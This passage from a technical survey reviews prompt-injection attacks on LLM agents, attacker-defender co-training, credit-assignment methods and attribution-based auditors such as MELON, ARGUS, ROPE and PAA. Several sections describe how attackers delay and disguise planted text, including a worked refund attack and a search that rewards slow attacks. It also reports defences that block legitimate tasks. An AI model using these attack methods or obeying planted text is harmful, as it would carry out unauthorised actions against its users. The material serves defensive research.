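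CoER runs a quarter of its attacked training tasks against older attackers and another quarter against older defenders, so that neither player adapts only to the latest version of the other. In a single training run, this lowered the success rate after co-training from 28.5% to 26.4%. Reusing only old attackers, as the earlier system ARLAS does, gave 28.0%. These differences are small enough that another training run might change the order of the results.

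### A reward for delay

Yang and colleagues, who built CoDeL, first tested whether delay affects existing defences. They rewrote 48 attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark by hand so that the harmful request looked like part of the agent's normal work and came after several reasonable tool calls. They kept the attacker's goal, the insertion point and the harmful tool the same.

| Defence | Original attacks | Rewritten attacks |
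|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 6.2% | 20.8% |
| TSGuard | 8.3% | 54.2% |
| PIGuard | 14.6% | 33.3% |

Every defence did worse, although the rewriting changed the disguise as well as the delay, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

Yang and colleagues measure delay as the number of turns from when planted text enters the run to the first action that serves the attacker. A language model finds that action by comparing the attacked run with a run of the same task without an attack. The researchers then divide the delay by the length of the longer run, which gives a value between 0 and 1.

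CoDeL's attacker doesn't learn by changing its weights. A fixed model, GLM-5.2, proposes attacks, and a tree search decides which proposals to develop further. The tree branches first by the turn at which the text enters, then by the method of attack and finally by the exact text. At each branching point, the search chooses the option $v$ with the highest score:

$$\frac{N_v^{\text{succ}}}{N_v}\,\tilde{\Lambda}_v + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_u}{N_v}}$$

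Here $N_v$ is the number of times the search has tried the option, $N_v^{\text{succ}}$ is the number of successes, and $\tilde{\Lambda}_v$ is their average delay. The second part of the formula favours options the search has rarely tried, and $C$ sets how strongly it does so. $N_u$ is the number of visits to the branching point.

Because of the multiplication, a slow attack can outscore a more reliable fast one. In a ten-turn run, an attack that works 90% of the time and takes effect after one turn scores 0.09 on the first part of the formula, while one that works 30% of the time and takes effect after four turns scores 0.12. An outcome reward would give the fast attack three times the slow attack's score on average.

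The tree also gives the attacker a simple kind of credit assignment. Every success counts toward the insertion turn, the method and the text that produced it, so the search can identify a method that works even if one wording fails. However, these counts carry over as the defender changes, so they have the problem of outdated credit described in the previous section. If a method succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts against an early defender and then failed 15 times in a row against a later one, its recorded success rate would still be 40%.

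Yang and colleagues score the defender on single steps, without following the attack through to the harm. They replay the run until the defender has just read the planted text, then sample eight possible next steps and score each one separately. A step earns 2 points for resisting the attacker and loses 8 for carrying out the attack, with separate scores for making progress on the user's task and for using the correct format. They then multiply the advantage by up to 2.5, depending on how long the original attack took to work.

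Scoring a single step makes credit easy to assign, but it may be the wrong step to score. In the refund case, the agent could reasonably look up the order right after reading the false digest. The judge is instructed to count a step as safe if the agent ignores the attacker and continues the user's task, so a lookup would probably pass. A defender that would later refuse the third refund and one that would pay it could both take this step and get the same score. If all eight samples get the same safety score, those scores contribute nothing to the advantage. Giving more weight to a slow attack doesn't help, because the weight multiplies an advantage that contains no information about the later decision.

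Rewarding delay nevertheless improved the results. On AgentDojo, with a 7-billion-parameter model, the full system reduced the attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2%. The rate was 7.0% when the search did not reward delay and 7.6% without the extra weight in the defender's training. Perhaps the search finds better-disguised texts and the defender learns to recognize them on first reading, which would protect it without any training on the later decision.

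The delay term helped the attacker too. When Yang and colleagues trained the attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker's success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. Without the delay term, it levelled off near 51.0%. They used attacks from the fixed-defender run to build LatentDojo, a test set of 132 delayed attacks. PIGuard's failure rate on LatentDojo rose from 26.3% for the shortest delays to 42.1% for the longest, while CoDeL had the lowest failure rate of the defences tested at every delay. CoDeL had an advantage because the same search method produced both its training attacks and the test attacks.

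The delays in CoDeL's attacks are short for long-horizon agents. The attack patterns that start the search aim for delays of zero to three turns, although the search can find longer ones, and the published example has a delay of two. Each attack enters at a single turn, so the training covers delayed attacks but not attacks split across several turns. Yang and colleagues tested only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and they suggest that larger models might notice a delayed attack sooner or be more easily persuaded by a plausible justification.

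### Collecting attacks before training the defender

RETA trains the two sides at different times, so neither faces a changing opponent. It first trains an attacker against a frozen model and saves every successful attack, then trains a defender on the saved attacks. Because the model is frozen, estimates of what works against it can't go out of date while the attacker is learning. The drawback is that the defender never trains against attacks devised in response to its own improvement.

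To discourage the attacker from reusing one successful way of presenting a request, much as GPT-Red's early attacker did, He and colleagues added a reward for variety. The software keeps a running dictionary of the strategies in earlier attacks, and the attacker earns more for a success that the dictionary doesn't already cover. A similar bonus could in principle favour delayed or divided attacks, but only if the dictionary recorded timing and placement as part of a strategy.

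The defender earns its rewards on complete runs, for rejecting the attacker's task, finishing the user's task and explaining how its actions fit the user's request. The explanation is the main difference from the other systems. After each tool output, the defender reasons about whether its next action follows from the user's task, instead of trying to recognize an attack in the output. He et al. argue that an attacker can always reword the planted text, while the user's request stays the same.

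Their preliminary tests support the concern about wording. Across several existing defences on one small model, the most successful fixed attack against each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. Against RETA, six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded 2.9% of the time on average on one model and 3.8% on another, and none exceeded 10%. When Yang and colleagues retrained RETA, they measured an attack success rate of 11.9% on AgentDojo, compared with 4.2% for CoDeL. They used a different model and set of attacks, and they were testing a competitor to their own method.

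Comparing each action with the user's task should catch an agent that is about to send a resignation letter instead of an out-of-office reply. It may be less effective against the refund attack, because paying a customer whose refund had bounced would fit the user's request. The payment was wrong only because the claim that the refund had bounced was false.

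## Methods for assigning credit in long agent runs

Most credit assignment methods keep the outcome reward and change how training divides it among the turns. Zhang counts 56 of them for language models, published between January 2024 and July 2026. One reason for the interest is the echo trap, a failure that the RAGEN study observed in agents trained with GRPO. The agents settled into repeating the same actions, such as calling one tool repeatedly with the same parameters, because the reward for the whole run didn't distinguish useful actions from redundant ones.

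### Learned value functions and temporal differences

The earlier table for the hijacked run assumed that someone knew the chance of a good ending before and after each turn. A critic, such as the one in CoER, learns to predict this value. The change in its prediction from one turn to the next, together with any reward received in between, is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$$

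With only an outcome reward, $r_t$ is zero until the last turn, and there is no value to predict after that turn. Training moves each prediction toward the reward plus the next prediction, so the critic can learn from a turn before the run ends. This helps with lucky wins, as in Sutton's board game. If the critic values the unfamiliar position at 0.5 and the bad position that follows at 0.1, learning from the next prediction lowers the first value, whereas learning from the win would raise it.

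The same errors give the agent its advantages. A common formula, Generalized Advantage Estimation, adds later errors to each turn's own error with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \geq 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The setting $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The table shows its effect on a failed four-turn run with no discount ($\gamma = 1$).

| Turn | Prediction before the turn | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
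|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

With $\lambda = 0$, each advantage is just the TD error, so its accuracy depends on the critic's. With $\lambda = 1$, each advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction before the turn. This penalizes a mistake even if the critic missed it, but it also penalizes the harmless first turn.

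Zhang describes several critics for agents. AgentPRM trains a critic to estimate the value of each turn in tool use, coding and web navigation. It needed about an eighth as much data as a version that estimated values by sampling many continuations. ArCHer uses one critic to value whole turns and a separate learner to choose the tokens within them. In its tests, this two-level method learned good multi-turn behaviour, but ordinary PPO with run-level rewards did not. SWEET-RL gives its critic information that the agent does not have, including the correct answer and the rest of the run.

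Developers can also measure the value of a point in a run directly by restarting from it several times and averaging the rewards, as VinePPO does for maths problems. With eight continuations, an estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.18, so a real drop of 0.2 could easily go unnoticed. Each continuation also has to use the tools again, and Zhang notes that resetting a test environment can take seconds to minutes.

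### Comparing actions taken from the same state

GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization) doesn't need a critic. The training software finds steps at which runs of the same task reached the same observation, such as one page of search results, and compares what followed. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds on GiGPO, gives the step advantage as

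$$A_t^{S} = \frac{g_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $g_t$ is the discounted reward from that step onward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the matching steps. Some versions omit the division by $\sigma$. GiGPO multiplies the result by a fixed weight and adds it to the run's ordinary GRPO advantage.

Suppose three shopping runs reach the same results page and the discount is 0.9 per turn. The first run opens the right product and finishes two turns later, for a return of 0.81. The second opens a wrong product, goes back to the results page and then follows the first run's path, so its two visits to the page have returns of 0.66 and 0.81. The third run fails and gets 0. The mean over the four visits is 0.57. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the second run's wrong choice gets an advantage of +0.09 and its later, correct choice gets +0.24. GRPO would give both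 choices the same advantage.

GiGPO's published results come from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated store. With a 7-billion-parameter model, replacing GRPO with GiGPO raised the success rate from 77.6% to 90.8% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 75.2% on WebShop. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 72.8% to 86.7% on ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 67.4% on WebShop.

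Other teams measured much less benefit from GiGPO on search tasks. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that GiGPO averaged lower than GRPO over four benchmarks, both with a 4-billion-parameter model (26.5% against 29.5%) and with a 30-billion-parameter one (29.7% against 32.5%). In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured a gain with a 32-billion-parameter model (38.2% against 33.3%) and a small loss with an 8-billion-parameter one (26.1% against 27.7%). On GAIA, a set of research questions, GiGPO reached 13.3%, against 34.3% for GRPO. Some of the difference between search tasks and simulated environments is probably due to how often runs overlap. A simulated house or store has a limited number of screens, so different runs often reach the same one, while two agents searching a large collection of documents seldom read exactly the same text.

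### Mixing run-level and step-level credit

When only a few runs pass through a state, the step comparison is noisy. The run-level advantage is available for every turn but is the same for all of them. GACA (Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment) uses both, and sets the proportion separately for each turn:

$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)A^{E} + \lambda_t A_t^{S}, \qquad \lambda_t = \min\{0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1\}$$

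$A^E$ is the run-level advantage and $A_t^S$ is GiGPO's step advantage. The weight $\lambda_t$ (unrelated to the $\lambda$ used for critics) depends on $c_t$, which measures how surprising the agent's response was. The software computes $c_t$ by averaging the negative log-probability of the response's tokens and dividing by the average for the run, so a typical response has $c_t = 1$.

For a turn with a run-level advantage of +0.4 and a step advantage of −1.0, a response of typical surprise gives the step advantage a weight of 0.75, so the mixed advantage is −0.65. A very predictable response, with $c_t = 0.2$, gives −0.37. At twice the average surprise, only the step advantage counts, so the result is −1.0.

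The reasoning is that a surprising response marks a point where the agent might have done something else, so the choice is more likely to have mattered. A check on 64 states partly supports this. When the researchers sampled new responses, pairs of them led to different actions 17.9% of the time in the more surprising states and 10.4% of the time in the less surprising ones.

On ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, run-level credit alone reached 85.9%, step-level credit alone 84.6%, the best fixed mixture 93.1% and GACA 96.9%. Shuffling the weights among the turns of each run reduced GACA's result to 88.5%, so it matters which turns get which weights. However, the researchers trained only one model of each size and reported the checkpoint that did best in validation. Matched controls are also important, because GACA's gain is 11 points over run-level credit in the same set-up but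 would be 24 points over the published GRPO score of 72.8%.

### Judging actions in hindsight

A run that ends well contains information about which actions helped. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use it in a method called HCAPO. (This is a different team from the one behind ClawTrojan.) They compare how likely an action is once the successful outcome is known with how likely it was beforehand:

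$$\rho_t = \frac{h(a_t \mid s_t, s_{\text{final}})}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad Q_t = \rho_t\,\gamma^{T-t}R$$

HCAPO estimates the numerator of its credit ratio by adding the successful outcome to the model's prompt and computing the probability of the action's tokens. It substitutes the average of these hindsight scores over the run for the denominator. A ratio above 1 increases the action's share of the reward, and a ratio below 1 reduces it. HCAPO then limits extreme ratios, normalizes the values and adds them to the GRPO advantage. In successful runs, it discards any negative hindsight credit.

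Suppose a successful run has three actions with hindsight scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. Dividing each score by their average, 0.5, gives ratios of 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6. The true ratio divides each score by the probability the model gave that action before knowing the outcome. If the first action was routine, that probability might have been 0.9, making its true ratio 1. If the second action's probability was only 0.1, its true ratio would be 3. Using the average instead can therefore favour predictable actions over those that the outcome helps explain.

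Tan and colleagues report that HCAPO, with a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 73.8% on WebShop and 91.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 66.1% and 77.6% for GRPO. An optional step that spreads credit over neighbouring turns raised the ALFWorld score to 96.9%. The GRPO scores are identical to those in the GiGPO paper, which reports 75.2% and 90.8% for GiGPO. The basic version of HCAPO is clearly better than GRPO's outcome reward but about level with GiGPO.

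### Measuring progress toward a known answer

In TRACE, Tao and colleagues measure progress by how predictable the correct answer has become. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model reads the run so far and assigns a probability to every token of the answer. The average log-probability is zero or below, and its distance from zero, plus a small constant, is the gap $d_k$ that remains after $k$ tool calls. The credit for the next call is

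$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Halving the gap gives a credit of about +0.69, whatever the gap's initial size. If the gap goes from 4 to 2 after a useful document, stays at 2 after a redundant search and returns to 4 after a misleading page, the credits are +0.69, 0 and −0.69. They add up to zero because the gap ends where it began, so an agent can't collect more of this credit by adding pointless turns.

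Sometimes a search lists the right document, but the answer appears only when the agent opens it. TRACE therefore averages each tool call's credit with those of the next two calls, using weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. The search gets a credit of about +0.23 if it leaves the gap unchanged, opening the document halves the gap, and the third call has no effect. TRACE also uses the final reward, through the run's GRPO advantage and an extra term for the last few tool calls.

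Tao and colleagues trained on synthetic search questions that require several documents, with up to 60 tool calls per run. The average score across four benchmarks rose from 29.5% with GRPO to 34.0% with their method for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 32.5% to 38.1% for the 30-billion-parameter model. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard search questions over a fixed collection of documents, the smaller model scored 30.0% with GRPO, 32.4% when the credit was the raw change in log-probability, and 35.5% when it was the logarithm of the ratio. Each figure comes from a single training run.

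### Using the agent's own citations

Yin and colleagues get information about individual turns from the agent itself. Each time the harness compacts the conversation, the agent writes the summary and cites the turns that supplied important evidence. An agent could exploit this by citing everything, so the software checks the citations against other runs of the same task. It multiplies the run's advantage by a weight for each turn:

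$$\hat{A}_t = w_t\,\hat{A}$$

In a successful run, a cited turn normally gets a moderate boost. The boost is larger if matching turns are cited in at least two successful runs and no failed runs, and it is removed if a match is cited in any failed run. Summaries and final answers in successful runs automatically count as cited. In a failed run, a cited turn gets an increased penalty if matching turns are cited in at least two failed runs and no successful runs. All other turns keep a weight of 1.

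For a group with six successes in eight runs, the GRPO advantage is +0.58 for a successful run and −1.73 for a failed one. If the two larger weights are both 2, a turn cited only by successful runs gets +1.15, and a turn cited only by failed runs gets −3.46. A turn cited by both kinds of run keeps the original advantage of +0.58 or −1.73.

On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit scored 40.6% with the 8-billion-parameter model and 47.0% with the 32-billion-parameter one, compared with 27.7% and 33.3% for GRPO. Some of that gain comes from summaries, which the GRPO agents didn't have. SUPO, which uses summaries but gives every turn the same credit, scored 32.1% and 36.9%. The test set has only 83 questions, so Self-Credit's lead over SUPO is seven or eight questions. On GAIA, a smaller Gemma model improved from 34.3% to 39.2%.

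The agent's citations were of little use without the comparison between runs. When Yin and colleagues removed the comparison and boosted every cited turn in successful runs, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 28.9%, lower than it scored with SUPO.

### Test runs are getting longer

In a survey first posted in April 2026, Zhang observed that researchers had tested credit methods on runs of 5 to 30 turns, while agents in real use often take 50 to 100 or more. Zhang warns that at that scale, even assigning credit to single turns may take a lot of computation and become statistically unreliable. He expects methods that group turns into larger units to do best, but notes that current ones usually have only two levels. The table compares the five methods, with gains in percentage points over outcome reward alone.

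| Method | Tests | Model sizes (billions of parameters) | Run length | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | ALFWorld, WebShop | 1.5 and 7 | Typically 5–20 turns | 9 to 14 |
| HCAPO | ALFWorld, WebShop | 7 | Typically 5–20 turns | 8 to 14 |
| GACA | ALFWorld (matched test) | 1.5 | At most 50 steps | 11 |
| TRACE | Four search benchmarks | 4 and 30 | At most 60 tool calls in training | 5 to 6 |
| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus | 8 and 32 | 38–39 turns on average | 13 to 14 |

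Zhang gives a range of 5 to 20 turns for the two benchmarks. Agents trained with Self-Credit clearly exceeded 30 turns and ran about three times as long as those trained with GRPO. TRACE allowed up to 80 tool calls in evaluation, but that limit doesn't show how many the agents usually made. It also capped training runs at 48,000 tokens, well below the 131,000 that Zhang cites for software engineering. Yin and colleagues list one critic-based method, Odysseus, whose paper title mentions games of more than 100 turns.

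A longer run doesn't necessarily have a longer delay between a decision and its effect. In TRACE's search tasks, looking two calls ahead worked well, while the longest window Tao and colleagues tried scored 28.9% on BrowseComp-Plus, slightly below GRPO. The useful effect of a search usually appears within a few calls. But in the invented hijacked run, the agent accepted the false claim at turn 6 and made the payment 32 turns later, at turn 38.

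### Credit when an attacker writes some of the observations

The experiments on these five methods used household, shopping and search tasks, with no attacker planting text. Of the co-training systems described earlier, two do use finer credit against attackers: CoER has a critic, and CoDeL scores a single step. But CoER's comparison with GRPO used fixed training attacks, so it doesn't show whether a critic can keep up with an attacker that is learning. The problems below are predictions based on how the methods calculate credit, not experimental results.

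**Value functions.** A critic trained against one attacker can misjudge attacks from another. Suppose early attacks give direct orders, and the critic learns to lower its prediction when the agent accepts one. A new attacker plants a plausible false claim instead. Accepting it reduces the true chance of a good outcome from 0.9 to 0.5, but the critic still predicts 0.9. With $\lambda = 0$, accepting the claim gets an advantage of 0 instead of −0.4, and the penalty falls on whichever later turn lowers the prediction. A higher $\lambda$ carries some of the penalty back to the mistake, but also to the harmless turns in between.

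SWEET-RL's approach might help here. The training software has a record of which passage the attacker wrote and what the attacker's goal is, so developers could show both to the critic and hide them from the defender. The critic would then not have to recognize each new style of attack. It would still have to learn how often accepting a planted claim leads to harm, and that frequency changes as the attacker and defender adapt.

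**State matching.** GiGPO needs several runs that reach the same observation, and planted text changes observations. If the attacker writes a different text for each run in a group, the tool outputs containing those texts won't match. If all the runs resume from one insertion point with the same text, they match at the first turn and diverge later. Comparing them at that first turn is much the same as comparing whole runs, which GRPO already does.

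Matching can also pair situations that only look alike. Two agents may be viewing the same payment record, but one of them accepted a false claim twenty turns earlier. GiGPO would compare what they do next and could correctly penalize the payment, but not the earlier acceptance. Some newer methods also require the recent history to match, which makes the comparison fairer but produces fewer matches.

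GACA uses the same matches and relies more on step-level credit when the agent's response is surprising. This creates another problem, because a good attack makes the harmful action look like the obvious next step. If an attack makes a refund look due, the agent may issue it with a very predictable response. GACA would then give more weight to the run-level advantage at the turn where the step-level comparison was most needed.

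TRACE needs a short, known correct answer because it measures progress by how well a frozen model can predict that answer. "No harm occurred" doesn't work because it describes everything the agent did during the run, and predicting a few words can't measure progress toward that. The answer to the user's task doesn't work either. In the refund case, the agent did nearly all the work the user wanted, so a correct answer to that task could have become more predictable even as the agent moved toward the unauthorized payment.

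Developers could instead track the probability of the harmful action, such as the exact payment the attacker wants, and penalize the agent when that probability rises. But TRACE assigns a single credit to each action and the observation that follows it. If the agent opens a file it needs and the file contains planted text, the probability of the payment may jump, and training would penalize the agent for opening the file. An attacker who controls what the agent reads can therefore make sensible decisions look bad. Zhang distinguishes a bad decision from a decision made without crucial information, and finds that most current methods don't separate the two.

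**Hindsight.** HCAPO multiplies its ratio by the final reward, so a reward of 0 makes the hindsight value 0 at every turn. If a hijacked run gets 0, as in the simple reward used earlier, HCAPO can't identify the turn that caused the hijack. A reward of −1 could be worse. With the successful outcome still in the prompt, actions with ratios of 1.8 and 0.6 would get −1.8 and −0.6, so the action that looked more helpful would get the larger penalty. Developers would have to replace the successful outcome in the prompt with the harm, and the model would have to recognize which earlier actions made that harm more likely.

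**The agent's citations.** Self-Credit relies on the agent to notice which turns mattered, but an agent that has accepted a false claim may cite it as evidence. The increased penalty requires two failed runs, so it doesn't apply if only one run in eight is hijacked. Yin and colleagues assume that turns contribute independently to the outcome, which isn't true of an attack split between two files. Runs that open only one of the files can succeed, so successful and failed runs may both cite each file, in which case the citations don't change the credit.

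The automatic credit for summaries creates another risk. Suppose an agent copies an attacker's claim into its summary and finishes the user's task, but the claim causes harm only in a later session. The run counts as a success, so training gives extra credit to the summary that preserved the claim.

A judge model could replace the agent's own citations, but it might accept the same false claim. Chen and colleagues warn that the step-level scores used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may share assumptions about what counts as progress. If the same kind of judge scored both training and testing, a defender could appear to improve while remaining vulnerable to attacks the judge misses.

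## Tracing a harmful action back to planted text

To stop an attack in progress, security researchers need to know whether planted text caused the action an agent is about to take. This is a form of the credit assignment problem, and labeling each action by whether planted text caused it could also provide a step reward. Researchers can get these labels by running the task again without the planted text, by tracing where the values in an action came from, or by having a model judge the action against the record so far.

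### Running the task again

In training, the software has a record of which text the attacker planted, so it can remove that text and repeat the task. Liu and colleagues labelled actions by comparing their 479 staged attacks on Claude Code and Codex with the paired ordinary runs. From both sets of runs, they extracted 3,112 boundary actions, which are messages or tool calls that could affect another system or person, change something that outlasts the run, or deliver a result.

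An action gets the label BLOCK if it achieves the attacker's goal or brings it materially closer, and if its effect depends on the planted text, meaning that without the text the agent would not have proposed the action or would have used different arguments. Every other action gets PASS. A model proposed labels for the attacked runs after seeing both full runs, the planted text and the attacker's goal, and the researchers checked each label. An outcome reward would have penalized all 1,611 boundary actions in the attacked runs equally, although 1,140 are BLOCK and 471 are PASS.

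The labels concern what the agent proposed, whatever happened next, so an unauthorized payment gets BLOCK even if the payment tool was down.

Comparing one attacked run with one ordinary run is unreliable because agents vary from run to run. Suppose an agent sends a courtesy email in 30% of its runs, with or without planted text. The email will appear in the attacked run but not the ordinary one 21% of the time ($0.3 \times 0.7$), which would wrongly suggest that the planted text caused it. With eight ordinary runs, the chance of this error falls to about 1.7% ($0.3 \times 0.7^8$), but those runs take eight times as much compute as one. Liu and colleagues had only one ordinary run per attack, so they also required evidence in the record that linked the action to the planted text.

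Later turns in two runs also stop corresponding once the agent opens a different file in one of them. *AttriGuard* (2026) avoids this by replaying one step at a time. Before each tool call, it gives the agent the same task and past actions but weakens the influence of outside content on what the agent does. The call goes ahead if a similar one appears in the replay. However, the past actions may already contain the attack. In the refund case, the agent had repeated the false claim in its own message. If the replay kept that message, the agent might propose the refund again even with the digest's influence weakened.

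*AgentSentry* (2026) replays original, masked and sanitized versions of the context several times at each tool output, without side effects. The repetition reduces the influence of chance, but the number of model calls grows quickly. Four replays of each of the three versions at every turn of a 40-turn run would add at least 480 calls.

### Masking the user's request

Outside training, nobody knows which text to remove. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, remove the user's request instead. They reason that once an attack has taken over, the agent's next action hardly depends on what the user wanted:

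$$P(a_{t+1} \mid u, a_{1:t}, o_{1:t}) \approx P(a_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t})$$

MELON runs the agent a second time with all the tool outputs, but masks the user's request by replacing it with a neutral one to summarize the content and carry out any instructions in it. If the original run proposes a tool call similar to one from the masked run, MELON treats it as an attack.

The masked run often reaches the attacker's task earlier because it has no user task to finish first, so MELON saves every tool call from the masked run and compares each new call in the original run with all of them. On the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24% but roughly doubled the number of model calls. It also raised false alarms on 9.28% of ordinary tasks. In every false alarm, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source.

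The refund attack doesn't fit MELON's assumption. The digest contained no order to pay, and it led to a refund only because the user had asked the agent to reconcile refunds. A masked run that looks for instructions might not propose that payment, so MELON could miss it. Zhu and colleagues also found that 73% of the 66 successful attacks they examined worked through the agent's text responses, which MELON doesn't compare.

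MELON can also flag legitimate actions when they depend on outside content. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on requests such as paying the latest electricity bill, where the agent has to get the amount and account from the bill. Only 1.6% of attacks succeeded, but MELON blocked at least one action in 35% of the ordinary runs. An agent trained with MELON's verdicts as step rewards would learn to avoid legitimate work.

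### Tracing values to their sources

Weng and colleagues' defence, ARGUS, lets the agent act on outside content but checks the evidence behind each action. It keeps a graph of what the agent read and did, with links showing which items led to others. When new content arrives, a model divides it into passages and marks each as benign or anomalous, depending on whether it fits the task and whether earlier benign evidence supports it.

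Before the agent takes an action that changes something, ARGUS traces each of the action's arguments back to the passages it came from. If any of those passages is anomalous, a model checks whether the benign passages alone would support the action. ARGUS also blocks actions that go beyond the user's request.

On Weng and colleagues' benchmark of 320 attacks, with GPT-4o-mini as both agent and auditor, ARGUS reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell from 92.5% to 87.5%. Without the labels on passages, the attack success rate rose to 25.0%. When people who knew exactly how ARGUS worked rewrote the attacks, 5.9% succeeded. For attacks hidden in messages between agents, the rate rose from 2.5% to 15.0%.

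An attacker can try to mislead the model that labels the passages. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026; a different team from ZoneClaw's) avoids this by using fixed rules about origin. Developers first list the parameters through which each tool could cause harm, such as the recipient of a payment. At the start of a task, a model reads only trusted information, mainly the user's request, and chooses a rule for each parameter. The rule might accept values only from the request, or also from a sender whom the user named and the platform authenticated, or also from the user's own protected records. It can also fix the value in advance.

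When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code looks for each restricted parameter's exact value in an accepted source and blocks the call if the value isn't there. Other parameters can come from any source, such as the wording of an email that the user asked the agent to write.

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentLAB's task injection attacks, which are staged across inboxes, calendars and files.

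| Agent model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with ROPE | User tasks completed under attack with ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.0% | 0.0% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.8% | 0.0% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.7% | 0.0% | 45.7% |

Their explanation is that staging can change what the agent reads and when, but not where a value comes from. An attacker's account number still comes from text the attacker wrote, whether the agent uses it on the next turn or forty turns later, so the delay that makes credit assignment hard doesn't affect this check. The test used attacks that AgentLAB had already released, so the attacker hadn't adapted them to ROPE. All three agents are older models.

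The explanation applies only to attacks that need a value from the attacker. In the refund case, the order number, amount and payee were all genuine. If the rules for the refund tool accepted values from the shop's records, ROPE would find all three there and allow the payment. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can steer an agent into choosing the wrong accepted value or taking an action it shouldn't take at all.

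Origin rules also can't be used to judge free text. In separate tests with fixed attacks, 51 got past ROPE. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user. In 21, it was in content sent to a destination that ROPE had correctly accepted, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had let a sensitive value be set entirely by content an attacker could write.

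The rules substantially reduce how many ordinary tasks agents complete. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks without a defence and 36.7% with ROPE. In one failed task, the user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, but the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE can't distinguish the real number from one that an attacker inserted, so it blocked the payment. A training label based on this decision would penalize the agent for doing what the user asked.

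### Path-Aligned Attribution

Liu and colleagues' auditing method, Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA), judges how the agent used a source as well as where a value came from. For each pending boundary action $b_j$, it receives

$$U_j = \langle I, P_j, b_j \rangle$$

The initial context $I$ contains the system instructions, the user's task, any skills and memory loaded at the start, and the available tools. $P_j$ contains every message, tool call and observation before the action. PAA doesn't receive the agent's private reasoning, the action's result or anything that happens after the action. It also doesn't receive the paired run or any indication of whether there is an attack.

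PAA begins by listing every piece of visible text as a possible source. It assumes an attacker could tamper with anything except the original system prompt and the user's task. A model then extracts what the user asked for, what they ruled out and which sources they designated, with a quotation for each.

Next, the model divides the pending action into elements, such as the operation, the recipient, the amount and each claim in a report. For each element, it looks for the source of the value and the source of the decision to use it. These can differ. For example, a bill may supply the amount of a payment that the user requested.

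The model then examines each link between an element and a source that an attacker could have reached. In most cases, PAA blocks the action if all of the following are true of at least one link:

- The passage that the model quoted appears in the source.
- The user's task doesn't justify using the source in this way.
- The source materially changes the element from what the task and its designated evidence support.
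- The source steers the decision without the authority to do so, or other visible evidence contradicts it.

Ordinary code checks the quotations and applies the final rule, but the judgements about justification, material change and steering come from the model. All the conditions must hold for the same link, so a suspicious recipient and an unrelated error in the amount can't together trigger a block.

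In the refund case, PAA divides the third refund into six elements, one of which is the claim that the customer never received the earlier refund. The digest supplied both that claim and the reason to act on it, and the agent had repeated the claim in a message. The user's task didn't justify this, and the designated payment record still listed the order as refunded, so PAA blocks the payment. It allows the two legitimate refunds, whose values come from the designated records and agree with them.

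The extra conditions are necessary because agents constantly use text that an attacker could have written. When Liu and colleagues replaced PAA's rule with one that blocked any action linked to such text, the new rule blocked 84% to 100% of harmless actions. When they kept the original rule but ignored contradictions with other evidence, the share of harmful actions it caught fell by 8 to 27 percentage points.

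### Results on the 3,112 actions

The table compares PAA with a version of ARGUS adapted to the same benchmark. "Caught" is the share of BLOCK actions that the auditor blocked, and "false blocks" is the share of PASS actions that it blocked.

| Auditor, its model and actions scored | Claude Code: caught | Claude Code: false blocks | Codex: caught | Codex: false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAA, Claude Sonnet 5, all | 86.1% | 6.0% | 86.0% | 7.7% |
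| ARGUS, Claude Sonnet 5, all | 44.1% | 32.5% | 47.3% | 15.8% |
| PAA, Claude Sonnet 5, tool calls | 86.9% | 7.0% | 87.5% | 7.1% |
| ARGUS, Claude Sonnet 5, tool calls | 75.4% | 48.1% | 77.8% | 20.0% |
| PAA, GPT-5.5, all | 88.9% | 21.9% | 67.9% | 14.0% |
| ARGUS, GPT-5.5, all | 52.6% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |

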